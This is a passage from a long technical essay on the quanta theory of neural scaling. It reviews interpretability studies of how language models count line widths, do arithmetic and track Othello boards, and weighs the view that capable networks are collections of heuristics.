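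To test whether frequencies affect scaling, Neumann and Gros varied the "temperature" of trained agents, which sets how randomly they choose moves. At low temperatures the agents repeated popular games, and the frequencies of the remaining positions fell more steeply with rank. The exponent relating playing strength to network size also changed, but its relation to that steepness was not the straight line that the quanta model predicts for loss. Neumann and Gros call the effect causal because, over the relevant range, the agents were as likely as before to favour the best moves. But the networks had already finished training, so the experiment changed which positions counted in the test, not what the agents had learned. The quanta model's central claim is about learning, so a test of it would have to change the frequencies during training.

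In Oware and Checkers, larger agents played better up to a certain size, and beyond it they played worse. Players remove pieces as these games go on, so many different games end in the same small set of positions, which are among the most common. In Oware, the larger agents judged these late positions better than the smaller agents did, but judged early positions worse. This hurts their play because a poor opening can lose the game, while even an unguided search can handle an ending with few possible moves. During training, the largest agent first improved on early positions and then got worse at them.

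This conflicts with the assumption that a larger network has all of a smaller one's skills and more. Neumann and Gros suspect that self-play is the cause. The value of an early position keeps changing as the players improve, whereas the outcome of a late position is already settled, so the network may overwrite what it learned about openings but not endings. A language model's pretraining text doesn't change in this way, so the result may not apply to pretraining. Removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete.

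### Forecasting an ability from its frequency

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it helps predict the training text. Under the threshold rule, a skill used with frequency p appears when the training set reaches about τ/p tokens. If parameters are the limit, the required model size is proportional to the skill's rank, and therefore to p^(−1/(1+α)).

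If a known skill helps with one prediction in a million and appeared at a billion tokens, the threshold τ is 1,000 uses. A skill that helps with one prediction in 100 million should then appear at 100 billion tokens. With plentiful data, it should need about 70 times as many parameters as the known skill if alpha is 0.083, and about 30 times as many if alpha is 0.35.

The hard part is estimating p, the share of tokens on which the skill would lower the loss. This can differ greatly from how often the topic comes up. For an isolated fact, counting the passages that depend on it might be good enough. For addition, one could search for sums, but adding also helps predict tables and invoices that contain no plus sign. For a skill like noticing a flaw in a long proof, someone would have to find the passages where it helps before any model had the skill. The forecaster also needs to assume that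 the new skill is about as difficult as the one used for calibration and that the network will have learned whatever the new skill builds on.

Nam and colleagues' predictions for five parity puzzles were almost a real forecast, but they had set the puzzles' frequencies themselves, and all the puzzles were equally hard. There appears to be no comparable forecast of a new ability in a language model, made in advance and then checked. Forecasts of average loss are much more developed. Merrill and colleagues' formula, fitted to models of up to about a billion parameters, predicted a loss of 2.05 for a transformer with 32 billion, and the measured loss was 2.02. This result does not show which skills the larger model gained.

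Developers can also change p by choosing different training text. Neumann and Gros cite a study in which networks trained on human chess games solved puzzles better when all positions appeared equally often in training than when they appeared at their natural frequencies. A forecast based on today's text could fail if a developer adds more examples of the skill. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can have a similar effect because it trains the model on tasks that are rare in text.

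By the same reasoning, users might notice later gains less. With alpha at 0.083, each thousandfold increase in learned quanta adds a little over half as many occasions when the model has the skill it needs as the previous thousandfold increase did. The later gains are also spread over far more skills, each so rare that one person might never need it twice. Someone who uses a model to write everyday letters could see almost no change between versions.

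This argument assumes that people's requests resemble the training text and that every use of a skill is equally valuable. But mathematicians often ask for things that are rare in that text, and a long task can fail because the model lacks one rare skill. In such work, a quantum that is learned late and seldom used could matter a lot even though it barely lowers the average loss.

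## Can the skills be found inside a network?

If a network consists of separate skills, researchers should be able to identify them inside it. Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt in the 2023 paper. Later studies in interpretability, the field that examines what networks compute internally, have used better tools.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

The 2023 method compares the gradients for individual predictions. If a network uses the same module for two predictions, both gradients should be large on that module's parameters and point in similar directions. If it uses different modules, the gradients should barely overlap.

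Michaud and colleagues computed a gradient for each prediction, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back, and scaled it to length one. They then turned the angle between each pair of gradients into a similarity,

$$s_{ij}=1-\frac{\arccos(\hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j)}{\pi},$$

which is 1 for identical directions, 1/2 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Finally, a standard algorithm called spectral clustering sorted the predictions into groups with high similarity inside each group. The user has to choose the number of groups, and their published examples come from a run with 400.

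The calculation takes a lot of computing power, so they used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens. The model had given each token a probability above 90%. They reasoned that a badly predicted token may have no mechanism behind it yet, and that a very well predicted one is more likely to depend on a single quantum. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier sequence, partly because they had trouble grouping these tokens in early trials. That failure is notable because copying by induction heads is the best-understood candidate for a quantum.

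Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters made sense. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, for example by predicting 19 after items 17 and 18. The correct tokens in this cluster differ, so a shared output can't explain the grouping. In another, the model predicts a line break in text with lines of limited width. Most clusters involved a single output token, but usually for a recognizable reason. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", which looks like a memorized phrase. Another contained predictions of the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", which looks like a rule of punctuation.

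If each cluster is a quantum, cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies with which quanta are used. Given the measured parameter exponent of 0.083, size should fall with rank to the power −1.083. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and called the two values compatible. But a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes nearly every exponent fitted to language models. Halving the reducible loss would take about 34 million times as many parameters at the lower end of that range, and about five times as many at the upper end.

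The uncertainty may be even larger. On multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. An error of the same size and direction in the language data would put the true slope near −1.54, which is too steep to fit the theory. The sample is also small. With alpha at 0.083, the hundredth quantum would help about five predictions in 10,000 and the thousandth fewer than one, but the slope comes from clusters ranked 100 to 1,000. Because the sample contains only easy tokens, cluster sizes also don't show how often text in general requires each skill.

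### Features and quanta

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for separate parts in a network's activity instead of its gradients. This small additional network learns to rewrite the activity at one point in the main network as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of thousands or millions. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

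Autoencoders with longer lists tend to find features for rarer concepts. This resembles a network learning more of the quanta sequence, but the autoencoder has grown, not the network under study. The result suggests that a single network represents a long tail of rare concepts, as one would expect from both the quanta theory and superposition. It doesn't show that the network learned each concept suddenly, or that a larger network would represent more of them.

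A feature is something the network represents, such as "this line is about 40 characters long", whereas a quantum is a computation that lowers the loss. A computation can use many features and share them with many other computations.

A list of features also has no natural length. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe feature splitting, in which a longer list replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, every training example would get its own feature. They tested transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, with room for about 4,000 and 32,000 features. At both sizes, the transcoders used nearly all the available features. We therefore can't count features to find out how many quanta a network has learned.

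The lists also leave a lot out. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer's activity in GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had 10% of the way through pretraining.

### How one model breaks lines

Line breaking was one of the 400 clusters in the smallest Pythia model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, breaks lines. The task is hard because a language model receives a series of token numbers, not an image of the page. In one of their passages, lines hold at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To predict the break, it has to count the characters so far, infer the maximum width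 from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of a word it has not yet written.

The researchers found ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and the features mark points along one continuous curve. When the researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages followed this twisting curve, which lay almost entirely in six dimensions. Position along the curve gives the count. A straight line would need enormous differences in magnitude to keep 150 counts apart, while a separate dimension for each count would use too many dimensions.

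The maximum width has a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head might respond similarly to five and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can tell them apart. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

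Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the activity in them with the average for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also misled the model by inserting "@@", which can mark a place to restart the count in listings of code changes. Some of the counting heads then attended to both "@@" and the previous line break, and the model became much less likely to predict a break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

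The study confirms that a cluster found by a crude method in a tiny model can correspond to a real and fairly tidy computation in a large one. But nobody has shown that the tiny model computes line breaks in the same way. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up with openly available models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks. This result is compatible with the quanta theory if the models were trained on different amounts of wrapped text.

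Line breaking fits the definition of a quantum less well. It has several parts, including predicting the next word, which can require almost any other skill. The counting can also be more or less precise. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate, and heads in the second layer sharpen it. Even then, a classifier that reads the count from the model's activity is typically off by about five characters. A network could therefore get better at breaking lines by refining its count, without acquiring anything new.

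Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a description in terms of features can be true but needlessly complicated, and they call this extra complication a "complexity tax". Ten features and all their interactions describe the same thing as one curve and a rotation. Autoencoders of different sizes divided the curve in much the same places, so the ten features aren't arbitrary, although some split further according to line width. In this case, at least, a list of discrete parts approximates something continuous.

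### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms in its parameters. Most of these are arranged in matrices, and the method writes each matrix W as a sum of very simple ones:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v_c, and writes to one direction in its output, u_c. There are endless ways to write such a sum. The method looks for one in which any given prediction needs few pieces, and removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged. Two pieces that cancel each other out therefore both count as needed, because removing only one would change the output. The condition also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because their combined effect would be far too strong if they all stayed in place.

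Two versions of the method from 2025, one by Braun and colleagues and one by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, recovered known mechanisms from toy networks. The 2026 version also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, the decomposition used about 10,000, and processing an average token required 205. Varying the limit eightfold hardly changed the number of pieces used, as one would expect if the pieces belong to the network and not to the method.

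The results look worse when the model is run on its pieces. The last column shows how far through pretraining the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss (natural-log units) | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

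With only the needed pieces, the model performs as well as it did about an eighth of the way through training. If the quanta theory is right, networks learn rarer skills later, so the decomposition may be missing the long tail of rare skills. It also breaks down under a deliberate search for harmful removals. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions differed moderately from the original's, and after 160 they bore no resemblance to them. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but these pieces are clearly not a full account of the network.

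Many pieces have a recognizable job. One responds to forms of "to be", and another to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before them. In the attention layer that the researchers studied closely, most pieces are spread over several heads. Two of these pieces work together to direct attention to the previous few tokens, and the model needs each on more than 96% of tokens, so neither is a narrow skill in the ordinary sense. The pieces are also smaller than quanta, since each belongs to a single matrix and a skill may need several, so the figure of 205 is not a count of the skills behind a prediction. The method has not yet been applied to models as large as the ones people use, although *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable version.

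Mechanisms that span several heads help explain a result in *On the creation of narrow AI*, which describes attempts to extract small specialized models from general ones. Skills often didn't correspond to any particular set of units that one could keep while deleting the rest. An extra penalty during training can push a wanted skill into removable units while the network unlearns others, but this changes the network, so it doesn't show where the skill was before. Skills that share neurons can still count as separate quanta if each has its own effect on the loss.

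### Rebuilding a small network from its quanta

Minniti and colleagues went further and tried to replace a whole network with a list of quanta. They trained a three-layer transformer with 29,196 parameters to turn digits into English, for example 346 into "three hundred forty six". They used 300 numbers of up to six digits and tracked the network throughout training.

For each output word e and each time t in training, they estimated how much the next update, averaged over all the training examples, would reduce the loss on that word. They then approximated this quantity, P, separately in each layer by a sum over candidate quanta:

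$$P(e,t)\approx\sum_q a_q(e)\,\rho_q(t),\qquad a_q(e)\in\{0,1\},\quad \rho_q(t)\ge 0 .$$

Here a_q records whether word e uses quantum q, and ρ_q shows when in training that quantum made progress. They stopped at 13 candidates because the next would have explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer.

The formula requires each quantum to be either used or unused on a given word, but it allows quanta to be learned gradually. Three of the 13 quanta still made nearly all their progress in the first recorded interval, and the others did so in separate periods between about steps 250 and 1,500 of a 5,000-step run. Quanta learned later tended to help with fewer words, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence for stepwise learning than the parity puzzles provide, because nobody designed this task to have all-or-nothing parts, but it comes from a single training run.

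The restriction to "used or unused" makes the fit worse. The 13 quanta explained 45% to 53% of the variation in each layer, while 13 unrestricted factors explained 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the total effect of the updates was harmful to the word in question, which the formula can't represent.

A working model built from the 13 quanta had 35.7% of the original's parameters. Given the correct words so far, it chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. Small disagreements add up over a whole number, and it named only 45.7% of unseen numbers correctly, compared with 70.3% for the original. An ordinary small network might imitate the original just as well, so compression alone is weak evidence for quanta. The quanta do make the model somewhat easier to interpret. To produce "forty" in 346, the model uses five of them, including one that is mostly active when the current group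 of three digits has a hundreds digit. Six of the 13 fitted a simple description of this kind reasonably well. The smaller model had no reusable part for zeros inside a number such as 3002, and the original made its worst errors on such numbers.

Minniti and colleagues caution that number naming has a short, known procedure and that they haven't tried the method on ordinary text. They don't know whether another training run would yield the same quanta, or whether changing a quantum in the rebuilt model predicts the effect of changing it in the original. The links between quanta are also not a unique circuit. Deleting all four links lowered the rebuilt model's accuracy by eight points, but this isn't evidence that the original has them.

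In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote 20 quanta by hand as a computer program, trained a model with that structure, and used its internal steps as extra training targets for an ordinary transformer. The transformer's accuracy at naming numbers rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. A good list of skills can evidently help a network learn, but in this case people supplied the list.

### What a larger network adds

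These methods all examine one network at a time, but the quanta theory is about how larger networks differ from smaller ones. Michaud has described three possibilities, which have very different consequences for interpretability.

The first is the quanta hypothesis, in which a larger network keeps the smaller one's mechanisms and adds others for rarer cases. Researchers could then apply what they learn from small models to large ones. The explanation of a typical prediction would stay about as short as before, but the full catalogue of mechanisms could run to billions of entries if alpha is small.

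Alternatively, a larger network might replace the smaller one's mechanisms with different ones. Findings from small models would then be of little use for understanding large ones, and researchers would have to start again with each generation. The new mechanisms could be fewer and more general, which might make the larger network simpler to describe, but researchers couldn't count on that.

Scale might instead mainly add mechanisms that a great many predictions use, each improving them all slightly. Every prediction would then draw on more parts, so old findings would remain true but become less and less complete. A short explanation of a single output might no longer exist, however good the tools. This possibility fits the gradual improvement in predicting most tokens in the Pythia models at least as well as the first does.

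Parameter decomposition could in principle distinguish these three possible effects of scale. If scale adds rare mechanisms, the total number of pieces should grow much faster than the number a typical token needs. If it adds widely used mechanisms, the number per token should grow as well. If it replaces everything, the pieces of a small model should have no counterparts in a large one. So far there is one detailed measurement, 205 pieces out of about 10,000 in a four-layer model, and no measurement of a larger related model to compare it with.

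## The case that capable networks are collections of heuristics

Nobody has listed the skills inside a large network, but the scaling theory seems to imply what most of the list would look like. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Loss falls with scale because larger networks have more skills.
2. Text rarely calls for most of these skills, so they must be narrow.
3. Most of what scale adds is therefore narrow.
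4. A capable network is therefore mainly a collection of heuristics.

### The view that heuristics are all there is

*Maybe a Bag of Heuristics Is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, defends the view that capable networks are collections of heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. Examples include a lookup that returns Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower and a rule that strengthens a "dog" feature when the features for dog ears and a dog's snout are both active. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The author thinks networks compute in this way, and that scaling mostly means learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them. A quantum would then be either a new heuristic or a new connection between two old ones.

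The author expects networks to keep working this way for the next ten years, however powerful they become. Such networks should improve with few sudden jumps, and be very good at some things while remaining bad at others. The post also quotes the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote about four years earlier that systems trained by reinforcement learning looked like "a grab bag of heuristics". Shah thought the heuristics would become more general but still not separate neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure.

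The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar claim about intelligence in general, that "there is no general master algorithm", only a huge number of special cases that people and machines learn. Gwern describes learning as a search through more and longer Turing machines, which are idealized computer programs. The special cases can be sophisticated, since a long program can do almost anything, including search.

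Some skeptics of scaling also see capable networks as collections of heuristics, but they think a vast set of simple heuristics could predict text well and still fail in situations unlike the training data.

The LessWrong post allows that networks may search or plan, but proposes that search and planning may themselves consist of heuristics. The maze search described earlier is an example. Its steps, such as "extend every route by one square", are simple rules, but repeating them finds a way through any maze that has one. A network that used them would still be a collection of heuristics by the post's definition, because heuristics must be simple and local but can apply broadly, as "extend every route by one square" does.

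With such a loose definition, the hypothesis excludes very little. The author concedes that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, and says the testable claim is that people will be able to understand the result. A commenter objected that simple parts don't guarantee this, since a computer is hard to understand even though its logic gates are easy to understand. Another commenter suggested narrowing the hypothesis, for example by requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others below it, but the author preferred to wait for more experiments.

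### Many small votes

Arithmetic is a hard case for the heuristics view because short general procedures exist for it, such as column addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J). Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered the four basic operations and used only numbers small enough to be a single token. They analysed only problems that the model solved.

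To find which components matter for solving a problem, the researchers ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then form the answer. These layers process each position separately and contain thousands of neurons each. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In each of the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for high performance.

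One of these neurons is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands, particular remainders or patterns of digits. Their effects add up, and no single neuron determines the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, has its score raised by all three.

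Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic of this kind. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number from heuristics that did not apply to it.

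This is strong evidence that many parts contribute to each answer, but the parts are less narrow than the word "heuristic" suggests. For example, about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 have an answer between 150 and 180, roughly 5% of those with an answer of zero or more. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

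Two of their other results fit the quantization model badly. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics took on their final form gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. In the smaller Llama model, errors came from weak contributions rather than from missing rules. The problems it got wrong had, on average, more applicable heuristic neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

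### Addition by rotation

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into two camps, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) belongs to the algorithmic camp, although it covers two models that the heuristics camp also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

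They found that the models represent each number by its position along a line and around several circles at once. On a circle with a period of 10, each number lies a tenth of a turn beyond the one before it, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. Adding two numbers then means adding two turns. For 27 + 48, seven tenths of a turn plus eight tenths makes one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On a circle with a period of 100, 0.27 and 0.48 of a turn make 0.75, the position for 75. The large circle gives the approximate size of the sum, and the smaller ones make it precise. The calculation for a circle with period T could use the identity

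$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}=\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T}-\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

and its counterpart for the sine.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the representations of the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's activations with a version built only from the line and four circles. At some layers, this nine-number description of the sum restored the right answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 numbers.

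Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two positions into their sum, and they only suspect that the models use an identity like the one above. The representation of the sum also influenced the answer less in Llama than in the other two models. They therefore allow that rotation may be one of several methods in the same network. Their description did worse than a general-purpose summary on three of five other numerical tasks, including integer division, so it doesn't cover everything these models do with numbers.

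The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that favours sums ending in 5 implements a remainder heuristic in one account and marks a position on the period-10 circle in the other. The activity of a neuron with a period of 100 rises and falls slowly as the answer increases, so within a limited range the neuron can seem to implement a rule for "answers between 150 and 180". A researcher who labels neurons one at a time will find separate rules even if the neurons together carry out a single procedure.

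Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines rough and exact calculations. One path in the network estimates the size of a sum while another works out its last digit. The exact path resembles a table of memorized results. A review of the paper describes one entry, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Each entry is narrow, but a hundred of them cover every pair of last digits. The network needs both paths to produce the right answer. For 46 + 39, an estimate in the eighties and a last digit of 5 leave only 85.

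### One adder, several uses

Two studies from 2026 asked whether a model uses the same arithmetic neurons for different kinds of question. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle of twelve and could answer by moving around that circle. It handles weekdays and hours the same way.

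The researchers showed this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February". Copying in the opposite direction made it output 14. Even when the model had output the wrong month, the copied activity produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

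Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in one layer. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's combined output indicates the sum's position on a circle with that period. This result best reconciles the two views, because a small set of specialized neurons carries out one procedure that serves several subjects. So far it covers only addition in one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model converts 14 to February.

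Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama models on arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. A model often solves a problem in one format and fails in another. The smallest model, for example, got 21% of multiplications right in symbols but 73% in code. The researchers identified the neurons that mattered in all three formats, then copied their activity from a successful run into a failed one. In the largest model, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons had almost no effect.

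By this stage, however, the copied activity already contains the correct answer. The repairs therefore show that the formats share the last steps, but not that the model interprets the problem the same way in each format. The shared neurons also didn't always have the same function. For addition, 54% received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, compared with only 20% to 25% for the other operations. Still, the quantization model assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, which doesn't fit a model that fails at multiplication in symbols but succeeds in code.

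### A board made of local rules

The clearest example of narrow rules comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters. It was trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal next. It was never given the state of the board, but linear probes can read the state of each square from its internal activity, and editing that activity changes which moves it predicts. The network therefore represents the board in some form.

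In 2024, a group of researchers investigated how it does this. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. For example, if the last move was A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron applies this rule only to these squares, whereas a person would apply it anywhere on the board. It also misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

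The network finds legal moves in a similar way. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of pieces can make a move legal. In three of the network's layers, the researchers found neurons that each detect patterns for a single move. Together, they identified about 75% of all the patterns almost perfectly. But disabling one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also uses a compact general algorithm.

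Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be sufficient for a board game but not for arithmetic, where no heuristic is likely to cover all possible results. The transformer's design may also favour local rules. To update the board one move at a time, the network would have to feed its finished board back into its early layers, which it can't do within a single pass. The training games also consisted of random moves, so looking ahead would not have helped the network predict them.

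### Rare skills and narrow skills

The evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Adding skills explains only part of the fall in loss, since the arithmetic errors suggest that models also improve by strengthening existing contributions.

The inference that rare skills are narrow is weaker. A skill's frequency is the number of predictions it helps, whereas its narrowness depends on how similar those predictions are. Predicting "time" after "Once upon a" is narrow, yet it is common in a collection of children's stories. Rare skills can also be broad. Llama's adder works on numbers, months, weekdays and hours, although most text contains no sums. A method for checking proofs could apply throughout mathematics and still help with very few tokens of web text.

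Even so, most skills in the long tail are probably narrow. If alpha is as small as 0.083, the billionth quantum helps with about one prediction in 71 billion, and it is hard to imagine a billion general methods. Isolated facts, names and conventions could easily reach that number. But this is a guess about what text contains, and the power law would be the same if some of the rare skills were very general.

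"Mainly" can also refer either to the number of skills or to how often they are used. In a network with a million quanta, those after the first thousand make up 99.9% of the list. At the same alpha, however, the first thousand would account for about two thirds of the occasions on which the network has the skill it needs. Almost everything that scale adds could therefore be narrow, while most of what the network does still depends on a much smaller set of widely used skills.

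### Many parts, narrow parts, no coordination

Calling a network a collection of heuristics combines three claims: it has many parts, each part is narrow, and nothing coordinates them.

The scaling models assume that networks have many parts, so their success in fitting loss curves is only indirect evidence that networks do. The circuit studies are better evidence because they find separate neurons and show what happens when those neurons stop working.

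Use frequencies are a loose guide to whether each part is narrow, as described above. The evidence from the circuit studies is mixed and depends on how much of the network counts as one part. A single arithmetic neuron follows a limited rule, but 28 of them together form an adder that works across several subjects.

The scaling models don't specify how a network coordinates its quanta. In the basic derivation, the loss depends only on how often the missing quanta would have helped and by how much. Suppose every quantum in one network acts independently, while in another some quanta control which others the network uses. If learning each quantum brings the same benefit on the same share of predictions, both networks have the same loss curve. The prerequisites that Minniti and colleagues add to the theory determine the order in which a network learns its skills, but they don't describe how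 it combines them on a new problem.

The circuit studies do find some coordination. Attention heads bring the operands together, groups of neurons use a common code for numbers, and Othello-GPT's rules all contribute to one representation of the board. None of this involves comparing alternative plans, but adding two numbers or listing legal moves doesn't require that. The models also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The LessWrong post acknowledges a further bias toward finding simple heuristics, because researchers can detect them more easily than complicated structures.

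A dispute in the comments under *Maybe a Bag of Heuristics Is All There Is* shows how easily people confuse the claim that a model's procedures have simple parts with the claim that heuristics don't generalize. The dispute was about tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 was unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, by far the most common kind online, which suggests a memorized special case. But it also did better on small shifts than on larger ones, and one commenter thought this suggested a general procedure that becomes less reliable with each step. The post's author replied that the model might have simple heuristics for moving from one letter to the next, and a limited ability to chain them. The author was defending the first claim, while the commenter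 had been arguing against the second. The author also conceded that a chain of such heuristics might count as an algorithm.

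## Why the scaling models leave room for general search

Michaud and colleagues allow a quantum to be an algorithm of any breadth, so a procedure that generates and compares plans could be a single quantum, as could the rule for the comma after "A few moments later". The scaling models don't exclude such a procedure, but their usual assumptions affect when a network should acquire it.

### Where a general module would rank

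Suppose a planning module helps with 1% of tokens, and take alpha to be 0.083, the value from the Pythia models. In the basic model, the module's rank k then satisfies

$$\frac{k^{-1.083}}{12.63}=0.01,$$

which gives k ≈ 6.8. The module would come about seventh in the whole sequence. At the invented price of a thousand parameters per quantum, a network with 7,000 parameters would already have it, and 10,000 tokens of text would contain 100 uses of it.

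The result isn't very sensitive to the inputs. If alpha is 0.35, the module ranks twelfth. If the module helps only a tenth as much as an ordinary quantum each time a network uses it, it ranks about 57th. Even a module that helps with one token in a million would rank around 33,000th, and a network with 33 million parameters could learn it.

The basic model therefore implies that a widely used general module appears in small networks or not at all, since larger networks only add entries further down the list. Both options conflict with the suspicion that planning appears late. Planning could still appear late if it hardly ever helps to predict the next token, because the module would then rank very low despite its generality. It could also appear late if quanta take up different amounts of capacity. The basic model assumes that they all take up the same amount, which is implausible for a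 list that contains both isolated facts and whole algorithms.

### When skills differ in cost

If the k-th skill helps with a share p_k of predictions, lowers the loss by Δ_k each time and takes up c_k parameters, a network short of parameters should rank skills by

$$v_k=\frac{p_k\,\Delta_k}{c_k},$$

the benefit per unit of capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a version of this rule for features that can take up a fraction of a dimension. At the lowest loss, one more unit of capacity would bring the same benefit wherever the network spent it, except on features that it already represents fully or that aren't worth representing at all.

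The problem is harder when skills are all-or-nothing. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) shows that choosing such skills on a fixed budget is the 0–1 knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with items of different weights and values. Ranking items by value per unit of weight then gives only an approximate solution, because a heavy item may not fit in the remaining capacity.

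Now suppose the planning module still helps with 1% of tokens but takes up as much capacity as 1,000 ordinary quanta. Its benefit per unit of capacity matches that of an ordinary quantum at about rank 4,000. A network can't include only part of the module, so it has to give up 1,000 ordinary quanta at once. The exchange is worthwhile when those quanta together help with less than 1% of tokens, which first happens in a network with room for about 4,500 quanta. If the module takes up as much capacity as a million ordinary quanta, the exchange becomes worthwhile at about 2.9 million. The module would then fill more than a third of the network, but the network would still gain because the million skills it gives up are so rarely useful.

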